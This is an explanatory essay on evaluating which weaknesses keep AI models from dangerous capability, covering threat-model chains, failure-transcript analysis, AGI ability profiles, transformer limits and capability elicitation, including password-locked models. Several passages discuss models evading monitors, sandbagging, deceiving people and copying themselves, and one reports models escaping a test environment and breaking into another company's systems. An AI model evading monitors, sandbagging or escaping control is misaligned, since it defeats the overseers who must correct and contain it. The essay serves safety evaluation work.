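# Which weaknesses keep AI models from being dangerous, and how to test for them

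## What does it mean for a weakness to keep a model from being dangerous?

An AI model may be unable to cause a catastrophe because it lacks one ability that the catastrophe would require. For example, a model might write excellent attack software but lose track of what it is doing during an intrusion that takes several days. A missing ability is a bottleneck, or limiting weakness, if a given route to harm requires it and gaining it would raise the chance of that harm more than fixing any other single weakness would.

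Companies and governments have a practical reason to care how long such a weakness will last. If it will persist, a model that performs very well in other respects may need only fairly light protection. But if the next round of training will remove it, stronger protection has to be ready before then.

### Models, agents and tests

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. By itself, such a model can only respond to its input. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, such as a command line or a file for keeping notes. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such tools, so it can act, receive the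 result and act again over many steps. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described agents in a 2025 call for proposals as systems "capable of pursuing complex goals with limited supervision". The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a claim that a model cannot do something applies to the model and its scaffold together.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment. Ideal conditions are the right standard for judging danger because a determined attacker will look for them. Testers try to approach these conditions through elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance with better prompts,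 better tools, a larger computing budget or fine-tuning (further training, for instance on examples of the task). A tester who puts little effort into elicitation will report weaknesses that the model does not have.

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause a specific harm and lists the steps that must succeed along the way. The worry that AI might cause a catastrophe is too vague to test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) has developers turn it into narrower claims, such as that a system's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) will not leave the server. One can then list the steps an agent would have to take to get the weights out, and test each one.

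### Three reasons why no harm occurs

Suppose a capable model has been in use for a year without leading to a catastrophe. The model may have been unable to cause one, or it may have been able to but never tried. It is also possible that the model, or a user with its help, tried and was stopped by a safeguard such as a monitoring system. Only inability is the kind of weakness that counts as a bottleneck.

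Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for deploying a system in much the same way. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, they accept that the system might be able to, for example by developing a weapon of mass destruction if it had free access to the internet, but claim that monitoring prevents it. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the system could cause a catastrophe and give evidence that it behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and to shift towards the others as systems grew more powerful.

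From outside, the reasons are easy to confuse. A model that refuses a request scores zero on a test, and so does a model that has no idea how to carry it out. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model past its restrictions. The same model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built working attacks from them. Its refusals come from training and are no evidence of a missing skill. Nor does good behaviour in a model settle whether it is dangerous: an obedient model can do great harm, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, if the person it obeys is malicious. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

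Some experimental evidence suggests that ability alone does not determine risk. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive (pursuing aims that diverge from what people intend), harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when the agent both completed the harmful objective and escaped the notice of a monitoring model. The combined score correlated with the models' average failure rates at 0.84, though the correlation dropped to 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, yet GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, a difference that Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. The 0.84 correlation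 supports multiplying the scores less strongly than it appears to, because the rule for counting failures already requires harm and evasion to occur together, and 13 models is a small sample.

Evading a monitor is partly a matter of skill, which blurs the line between a model that cannot do harm and one that a safeguard stops. A safeguard works only against a model too weak to get around it. Weakness in deception or planning can therefore keep a safeguard effective even against a model that has every skill needed to do the damage.

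### Harm as a chain of steps

Suppose a harm needs *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and call their chances of success p₁ to pₙ. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that the whole succeeds is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind for the phases of a cyberattack and calls it an AND-gate, since every phase has to work. For example, an attack might have five steps, four that each succeed nine times in ten and one that succeeds one time in ten.

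| Change to the chain | Chance that the whole succeeds |
|---|---|
| None (four steps at 0.9, one at 0.1) | 6.6% |
| One strong step rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 7.3% |
| All four strong steps rise to 1.0 | 10% |
| The weak step rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 59% |

If a step succeeds with probability p, perfecting it multiplies the model's overall chance of success by 1/p, which is a factor of ten for the weak step and about 1.1 for a strong one. Until the weak step improves, the overall chance stays at or below 10%, however good the model becomes at everything else. A test of one of the strong steps could at most distinguish a 6.6% chance of success from a 7.3% chance, so a high score on an impressive skill may mean little for risk. This also explains why Open Philanthropy said in its call that tests of offensive cyber skill are better than tests of general programming, and that tests of the key bottlenecks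 in an attack are better still.

Some harms are unlikely even though no single weakness limits them. If a harm takes twenty steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all twenty about 12% of the time, and making any one step perfect raises that only to 13.5%. Such a model lacks general reliability, which fixing one step won't provide. A harm may also depend on two weak steps. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of three steps and 10% of the time at each of two others, it completes all five 0.7% of the time. Raising one weak step to 90% brings the total to 6.6%, and raising the other as well brings it to 59%. Someone who tracked only the overall success rate would see little change at first and then a jump.

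The word "bottleneck" also has a related meaning that can mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses it for a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, based partly on experts' estimates of the resources each phase took in past attacks. Stages that take human attackers the most resources are a good place to look for danger, because a model that makes them easier helps attackers most. But the model may not be weak at those stages. For example, it may easily complete a search through code that would take a human team months of tedious work.

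### Where the chain misleads

Steps are often not independent. Anterola and colleagues define each phase's probability as conditional on success in all the earlier phases, which makes the product exact. But measuring each step in a separate test and multiplying the results can give the wrong answer, because one underlying skill may determine success at several steps. If two steps each succeed one time in ten, both will succeed one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always succeed and fail together. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model neglects correlation between stages. The error is smaller when only one step is weak, because correlation cannot raise the overall success rate above that step's own rate. In the earlier example, it could raise the overall rate from 6.6% to at most 10%.

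Retries weaken the argument more. An agent that succeeds at the weak step one time in ten, and can keep trying, has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. The whole chain then succeeds 59% of the time, the same as if the weakness had gone away. This only works if each try has an independent chance of success and failures use few resources and go unnoticed. If "one time in ten" means that the model can handle one kind of target in ten, retrying the same target doesn't help.

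Moving on to other targets might, however. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does. At a 6.6% success rate, a thousand attempts yield about 66 successes, which is plenty for a criminal who extorts small firms. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine similar models of cyberattacks, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. Their estimates came from human experts in one scenario and, at larger scale, from language models standing in for experts. The estimates suggest that AI raises risk through all of these factors, with none playing the key role. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the calculation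 still shows that a weakness that makes each attack unlikely to succeed does not hold back the total harm if the AI model also multiplies the number of attacks.

Finally, a model may be able to get around a weakness by causing the same harm another way. An intruder can get into a network through phishing (a deceptive message that tricks someone into giving access) or through a software flaw, and needs only one of them. Anterola and colleagues call this an OR-gate and write the chance of getting in as 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln). If the model succeeds with software flaws 10% of the time and with phishing 50% of the time, it gets in 55% of the time, so its weakness with software flaws does little to keep it out. Before calling a weakness limiting, evaluators have to check that every practical route to the harm requires the skill the model lacks.

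### Why the limiting weakness depends on the threat

A person who misuses a model can supply what it lacks. In the five-step chain, suppose the person succeeds nine times in ten at the model's weak step but only one time in ten at each of the others. Alone, the person completes the chain about once in 11,000 attempts, and the model completes it 6.6% of the time. If each takes the steps they are good at, they succeed 59% of the time. The model's uplift, meaning how much it improves the person's chance over what they could do without it, is enormous, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. In misuse, the worrying steps are therefore those that the model can do and the person cannot, and the weakness that limits the pair is at any step where both fail.

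The answer therefore depends on who is using the model. CSIS describes a ladder and a gate, where the gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible. Each actor starts with part of the ladder already built, in the form of expertise, money, materials or access, and AI adds rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds little for someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but a state with an existing nuclear programme may be only a few rungs short. On this view, a capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Some constraints, such as a lack of centrifuges, are not about ability, and a model can become much more capable without removing them.

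An agent acting alone has no human partner to fill the gaps in its abilities, so a single gap can make it fail unless it finds a tool or another system to handle that step. For a loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, Bengio and colleagues list abilities such as deceiving people, evading oversight and carrying out plans despite obstacles, and they stress that a system would need several of these together, over long periods and in real environments. In February 2026 they judged that agents still fell short. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both older models by then, had mixed results on the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines. That judgment came before July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

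Automated AI research, where models do the work of building better models, fits the chain poorly. The danger is that progress outruns people's ability to keep it safe, and a weakness may only slow the work, because human researchers can take over the parts the model does badly. If a model does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole takes 28% as long, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. As long as people do that 20%, even an infinitely fast model could not produce more than a fivefold speed-up, but that might be dangerous enough. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify no pathway to harm for this case and propose to watch whether a new model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

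Whether a model is too weak to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm, and for at least one kind, one can no longer assume that current models are too weak. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, a level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's case for releasing the model rests on safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. For each threat, evaluators still need to establish whether something prevents the harm, and whether that is a weakness of the model or something outside it, such as a guarded laboratory or a monitor that might fail.

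## How are candidate weaknesses found, and which have been proposed?

Researchers look for limiting weaknesses in four main ways. They identify the hardest steps in a threat model, read the records of failed runs, compare a model's abilities with a person's, or ask experts what models still lack. Each method finds candidates that the others miss. Researchers then need a further test to show that a candidate is limiting.

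### Working back from a threat

A threat model lists the steps that must succeed, so an evaluator can identify which ones would be hardest for a model. Open Philanthropy used this method in its 2025 call for proposals. Other things being equal, it preferred tests whose tasks are critical bottlenecks, meaning difficult steps that are necessary on a route to a global catastrophe. Its reason was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

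The call listed four abilities of particular interest: doing the work of top AI researchers, quickly mastering new environments with opponents, undermining human oversight, and attacking computer systems. Applicants who wanted to test a different ability had to supply a threat model showing that the harm required that ability.

Which step is hardest depends on the attacker as well as the harm. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a 2025 document to which more than 20 researchers contributed, distinguishes attackers with few resources from those with many. Poorly funded attackers care more about software flaws that are already public and how much a model can do per dollar, while well-funded ones care more about flaws nobody else knows of and the most a model can do at any price. A model that is bad at discovering new flaws would therefore hold back well-funded attackers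 more than poorly funded ones.

Everything this method finds is relevant to some harm, but it covers only the routes somebody has thought of. A list of steps also tends to leave out the work between them. An agent might pass separate tests of scanning a network, breaking in and stealing data, but still fail at a real intrusion because it cannot work out what to do next. Open Philanthropy tried to guard against this by asking that models score highly only if they can identify the subtasks, see how they relate and chain them together without supervision.

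### Reading failed runs

An agent's run leaves a transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it gave and the results that came back. To find weaknesses in transcripts, researchers read a sample of failed runs, mark where each one went wrong and sort the causes into categories with written definitions. This is called coding. Two people then code the same runs separately, to check that the categories mean the same thing to both. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

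κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of runs on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of runs and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.6. Once the categories are stable, software can apply them to thousands of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, published a step-by-step procedure in February 2026 for analysing transcripts with its open-source tool Inspect Scout.

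Transcripts can reveal problems that nobody would have put in a threat model. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher describes asking models to reproduce his own paper on a program that evolves 3D shapes, for which the original code is only about 500 lines long. Models had surprising trouble downloading and using CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a text. They also followed wrong leads while debugging, made up assumptions to get around a failure, and judged the resulting shapes badly. The trouble with CLIP may be a spurious failure, meaning one with an easy fix, such as installing the software beforehand. Bad debugging looks more like a missing ability. This was one person's informal test of models he does not name, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show what current models can do.

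Counting the causes of failure can point to the wrong weakness, because a run that fails early never reaches the later problems. Suppose a task has two stages, and an agent fails the first in 60% of runs and always fails the second. Then 60% of failures will occur at the first stage and 40% at the second, which makes the first look more important. But repairing only the first stage would leave the success rate at zero, while repairing only the second would raise it to 40%. To find the limiting weakness, researchers have to repair one stage at a time, or start some runs from the later stage, and see what changes.

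The transcript may also not show why an agent failed. An agent that runs the same search twice may have forgotten the first result, planned badly, or failed on purpose (known as sandbagging). *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* proposes testing whether a human reader can tell a sandbagged run from one where the model lacked the ability.

### The smallest research loop a model cannot automate

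The same list contains a proposal to "investigate automation blockers", which combines a threat model, automated AI research, with reading transcripts. Researchers would look for the smallest loop of AI research and development that a given model cannot automate, then explain in detail why it can't. For example, they might ask the model to fine-tune larger and larger models until it fails. The work would take an estimated two to eight weeks.

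A small loop makes failures easier to diagnose because fewer things can go wrong in it. If an agent fails at a month of research, the cause could be almost anything, but a failure to fine-tune one model of a certain size has few possible causes.

The proposal defines failure by cost. A model has automated a loop if it can do the work at the price of a human, or at some chosen multiple of that price. A model can therefore meet the standard with a low success rate if its runs are cheap. If each run costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*. For example, an agent that costs $20 a run and succeeds 5% of the time costs $400 per success. If a person would charge $1,000 for the same loop, the agent has automated it for less than half the human price. This holds only if someone can cheaply tell which runs succeeded.

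The purpose is to support an inability argument. If a model cannot automate even a small loop, developers might conclude that it cannot run a whole research programme. This inference is uncertain because models' abilities are "jagged", Bengio and colleagues' term for systems that excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. A model could fail at a small loop and still manage a larger one that doesn't depend on it. The research is also risky because, as the proposal acknowledges, a careful account of why a model cannot automate AI research would help people build one that can.

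### Comparing a model with a person

A threat model or a set of transcripts shows only the weaknesses that matter for the chosen tasks. A broader approach is to measure a model on each of a list of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's.

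Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. They use ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and adapt tests that psychologists give to people. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

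| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storing memories stands out. Storing memories here means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it, for instance by remembering a user's correction and applying it from then on without a reminder. A total score can hide such a gap, since a system with no ability to store memories and full marks on everything else would score 90%. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights let points for speed make up for having no memory.

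*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that strengths no longer offset gaps. One of its measures is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, which falls towards zero if any score does. In working memory, GPT-5 scored 100% for text, 50% for combining different kinds of input, 25% for images and 0% for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, while the geometric mean is 1.9%.

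One advantage of the geometric mean for judging danger is that it treats abilities as steps in a chain, where one failure ruins the whole. But it puts every ability in the same chain, even though a model that cannot remember sounds is no less able to break into a network. Determining which of the ten scores matter requires a threat model, so the separate scores are more useful than either kind of average.

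The profile can also make a weakness look more limiting than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system has the underlying ability, so they avoid relying solely on general tasks that it might solve by compensating for a gap. That suits a comparison with human minds, but an attacker only needs the model to complete the task, even if it does so by compensating. Reynolds points out that many models make up for their lack of lasting memory with very long inputs or by looking things up in external storage. A file of notes may be all the memory an agent needs for a week-long intrusion. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which adjusts the amount of reasoning to the question. A serious attempt to elicit the model's full ability would have used the strongest settings.

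The profile leaves out some abilities that matter for harm, including physical skills and specialist know-how, both of which matter in a biology laboratory. It also has no separate score for staying on course through days of work. Its main strength is a stable standard of comparison. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, argues that human abilities change little over time, while rapid AI progress can soon make a framework outdated if it is built on AI benchmarks with no human baseline.

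In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a similar list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, and propose a procedure for testing AI systems on them. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the tests, so the taxonomy was at first mainly a guide to where weaknesses might be.

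### Asking experts

In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked experts inside and outside AISI what separated the AI systems of September 2025 from systems that could automate most cognitive labour. They also reviewed the literature and held a workshop with AISI researchers. The study identified eight limitations, six of which appear in AISI's October 2025 summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*.

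Most of the people interviewed believed that scaling up large language models would be enough to reach AGI. AISI chose them to study what might happen in the relatively near future, and warns against reading the results as the full range of expert opinion. The choice probably affects the list, because people who expect scaling to work will tend to mention problems they think it can solve. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end might have named different problems. Even so, some of those interviewed thought AGI would require continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release.

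The first limitation is weak performance on tasks where success is hard to check. Models are easier to train further in mathematics and programming, because developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones, but it may take years to learn whether a strategic decision was good. AISI suggests that winning a competition that needs human judges, such as an essay prize, would be a sign of progress.

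The next candidate weakness is difficulty with long tasks. AISI would look for progress on tests like those of METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, and for evidence that the trend extends beyond software. It also proposes reading models' written reasoning for deliberate efforts to stay on task. The summary cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks, and projects from this that models will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2030. That projection is already out of date, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

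AISI treats complex environments as a separate problem because real work involves other people, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. It proposes tracking progress through field tests. In one such test, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, and Claude failed to make a profit.

The fourth limitation is poor reliability. Small errors add up over a long task, and models are often confident when they are wrong. AISI would track this by testing models on long chains of reasoning and for hallucination (inventing false information). It adds that a false answer doesn't always show a lack of ability, because training may have rewarded confident claims and some models have deceived people on purpose.

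The remaining two limitations are in adaptability, or learning on the job, and original insight. For adaptability, AISI points to tests of how well models use a long history of interactions, and to methods that let a model adjust its own weights, which would be a stronger sign of progress if they worked outside the laboratory. Most of the experts agreed that models' failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming in 2025. Signs of progress would include AI-generated hypotheses that hold up more often when tested, and AI-written papers in leading journals.

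The main reason to ask experts about weaknesses is that they can describe ones for which no good test exists. However, their impressions may come from older models, and their answers depend on the question. AISI asked about automating most cognitive labour, and asking about barriers to catastrophic harm would produce a different list.

AISI says that systems need further advances on all fronts before they can reliably automate most cognitive labour, but a particular harm requires only the abilities used in its own steps. Reliability, for instance, matters more to an employer than to many criminals. A company can't use an accountant who gets one tax return in ten right, but a criminal may be content to break into one company in ten. An attack that uses known methods may not need original insight. A list of the abilities that make a model dangerous would also have to include hiding from monitors,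 which few jobs require, and hands-on laboratory skill, which isn't cognitive labour.

### Which candidates fit which threat

The table below lists the main candidate weaknesses and rates each one for four threats. "Plausible" means that the weakness could be limiting if a model has it. The entries come from reasoning about what each threat requires, not from tests, and a strong model may already have overcome a weakness marked plausible. The entries allow for human help, except in the column for an agent acting alone.

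| Candidate weakness | Misuse in cyber | Misuse in biology | Agent acting alone | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of long tasks | Less likely if a skilled person steers | Less likely: the person runs the project | Plausible: nobody puts it back on course | Plausible, though people can split up the work |
| Errors and poor self-correction | Plausible where one mistake alerts the defender; less likely where retries are cheap | Plausible: a novice may not notice bad advice | Plausible: one error may expose it | Plausible where errors are slow to show |
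| Not learning from experience | Less likely in short attacks | Less likely: the person can learn | Plausible over weeks or months | Plausible: research builds on earlier results |
| Trouble in unfamiliar or messy settings | Plausible: networks differ and defenders react | Plausible: laboratory work goes wrong in unexpected ways | Plausible | Less likely: most work uses familiar software |
| Poor judgment where success is hard to check | Less likely: a break-in either works or fails | Plausible: feedback is slow and incomplete | Plausible, above all against opponents | Plausible: someone must choose what to study |
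| Lack of original insight | Less likely with known methods | Plausible only for new kinds of weapon | Less likely | Plausible |
| Inability to hide from monitors | Plausible: defenders watch for intruders | Less likely: the person can hide the work | Plausible | Less likely if the developer approves the work |
| Lack of physical skill | Less likely | Plausible if the person lacks it too | Plausible where the harm needs physical work | Less likely: most work is done in software |

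## How can a fundamental weakness be told from a temporary one?

Any of these candidate weaknesses could disappear with the next model or last for decades. People usually ask whether a weakness is "fundamental", but they use that word in at least four senses, each requiring different evidence.

| Sense | What it means | What would remove the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural limit | No setting of the model's weights would give it the ability | A different architecture, or a way of running the model that gets round the limit |
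| Frozen-weights limit | The model can't gain the ability while its weights stay as they were at release | Updating the weights during use, or a good enough substitute outside the model |
| Training limit | Suitable weights exist, but present training methods don't find them | New data or a new training method |
| Unfixed weakness | Nobody has fixed it yet | More work with existing methods |

A weakness that developers just haven't fixed yet is temporary. The other kinds count as fundamental here because they would survive more elicitation and more training of the same sort. Even so, an architectural limit lasts only as long as developers keep the architecture. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is probably due to its frozen weights, since a model whose weights never change can't store a new fact in them.

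People often mix these senses in disputes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) claims that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, "regardless of scale or architecture". But the paper traces this limit to the mixture of tasks behind the training data, so a developer might be able to move it by changing the data. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) suggests, from measurements of trained models on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, that some abilities may never emerge in certain architectures at any size. Such measurements can't show whether the architecture is incapable or the training didn't work. Ruling out every possible setting of the weights requires a mathematical proof.

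### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Proofs of this kind exist for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), sends them through a fixed number of layers, and produces the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of sequential steps.

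For example, suppose someone shuffles five cups with *n* swaps and asks where each cup ended up. A person would follow the swaps in order. A model can instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only about log₂ *n* rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with *n*, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

TC⁰ is complexity theorists' name for the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰.

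A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. After each pass it adds the new token to its input and runs again. If *f* is one pass and the dot means joining two pieces of text, then

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Each written token carries a result forward to the next pass. In the cup problem, the model can write down the positions after every swap, so each pass only has to track one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the model gains from different numbers of steps.

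| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best: only problems solvable with memory that grows like log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in *n* (such as *n*² or *n*³) | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

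The central step in their proof is to show that a slightly idealised transformer can use *t* written tokens to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which a chain of thought lets a model with few layers solve problems that would otherwise need many layers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers. Small transformers trained to write out their steps solved it at every length tested, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased those steps before the final answer. Models trained without written steps did well on short inputs, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, and models with more layers collapsed at greater lengths. The researchers also erased the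 reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop shows how much these models depend on their written reasoning. It doesn't show that every transformer must depend on it, because nobody knows how well a one-pass model could do on those problems in principle.

The theorems have limited bearing on practical tasks because they concern inputs that grow without end, and real inputs don't. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough for a million swaps, and a model with a few dozen layers could do that many. A theorem may also show only that a model can't solve every case of a problem. He and colleagues point out that a one-pass model might still solve nearly all of them. Conversely, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial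 number of passes through a large model would probably cost too much to run.

Agents routinely write out their reasoning, and they can also write and run programs. So although the one-pass limit is built into the architecture, it restricts very little of what an agent does. It could still help a monitor, because a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning without writing something down. However, the theorems don't guarantee that a human could understand what the model writes.

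### Sorting failures into spurious and real

No theorem covers most of the failures that evaluators see, so they have to judge from the failures themselves. METR (2024) published a procedure that sorts an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. The agent's software may cut off the instructions, or the agent may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change.
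- A real failure has no obvious fix. The agent may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or fail to use information from earlier in the run.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. An agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry would lead to mistakes elsewhere.

Evaluators first look for the most important causes of failure on a set of practice tasks. They fix every spurious cause and try to remove the others with training or a better scaffold. They stop when they have dealt with all the major types, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. Then they run the agent on separate test tasks, where they still fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but leave real failures alone. Using separate tasks shows whether the improvements work in general or only on the practice tasks.

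When a bad habit is hard to classify, METR counts it as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it, and its errors consistently go in the same direction. An agent that always assumes a human will finish the job has a spurious problem. If an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the cost of its plans, the problem is real because the errors go in both directions.

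METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the categories behave as it expected. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* adds that misclassified failures can make a model look either too weak or too strong. A real failure also need not be fundamental. One of METR's examples of a real failure is an agent forgetting its goal, which the next round of training might well make less common.

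### How much a finished model can still improve

In a companion study, METR (2024) measured how much post-training, meaning everything done to a model after its main training run, adds to an agent's score. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and estimation questions, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

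METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by adding better tools and having the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Testing a raw model can therefore badly understate what it could do, though outsiders may struggle to improve it much once the developer has trained it to act as an agent.

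The numbers are rough because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, had no direct access to the weights, and chose some tasks because an agent had already succeeded at them. METR also could not try methods that came later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. So even if current techniques can improve a model only a little, later ones may improve it much more.

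A gain of 25 points on one benchmark may mean more than the same gain on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the improvement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

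One example is chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Google's PaLM model came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, both trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. Prompting the smaller model to reason step by step improved its score more than moving to the larger model did. The prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute about ninefold (540/62 is about 8.7). It required no further training, though each answer took up to ten times as much computation.

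Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. So if a model falls slightly short of a dangerous ability, someone can probably close the gap cheaply. But the gain depends on the task. A model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. It then beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute on factual and mathematical questions, but didn't improve significantly at translation. Gains also can't be expressed as extra training compute when a model could not do the task at all without the improvement, because there is no meaningful baseline to compare.

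### Can fine-tuning reveal a hidden ability?

When prompting and tools don't help, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how well fine-tuning can tell these cases apart, using models whose true ability they knew. They trained a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

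On tasks that call for long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one type of problem often restored ability on other types, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. This often restored the ability too, but the result depended on how often the model succeeded at the start. The locked mathematics model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen.

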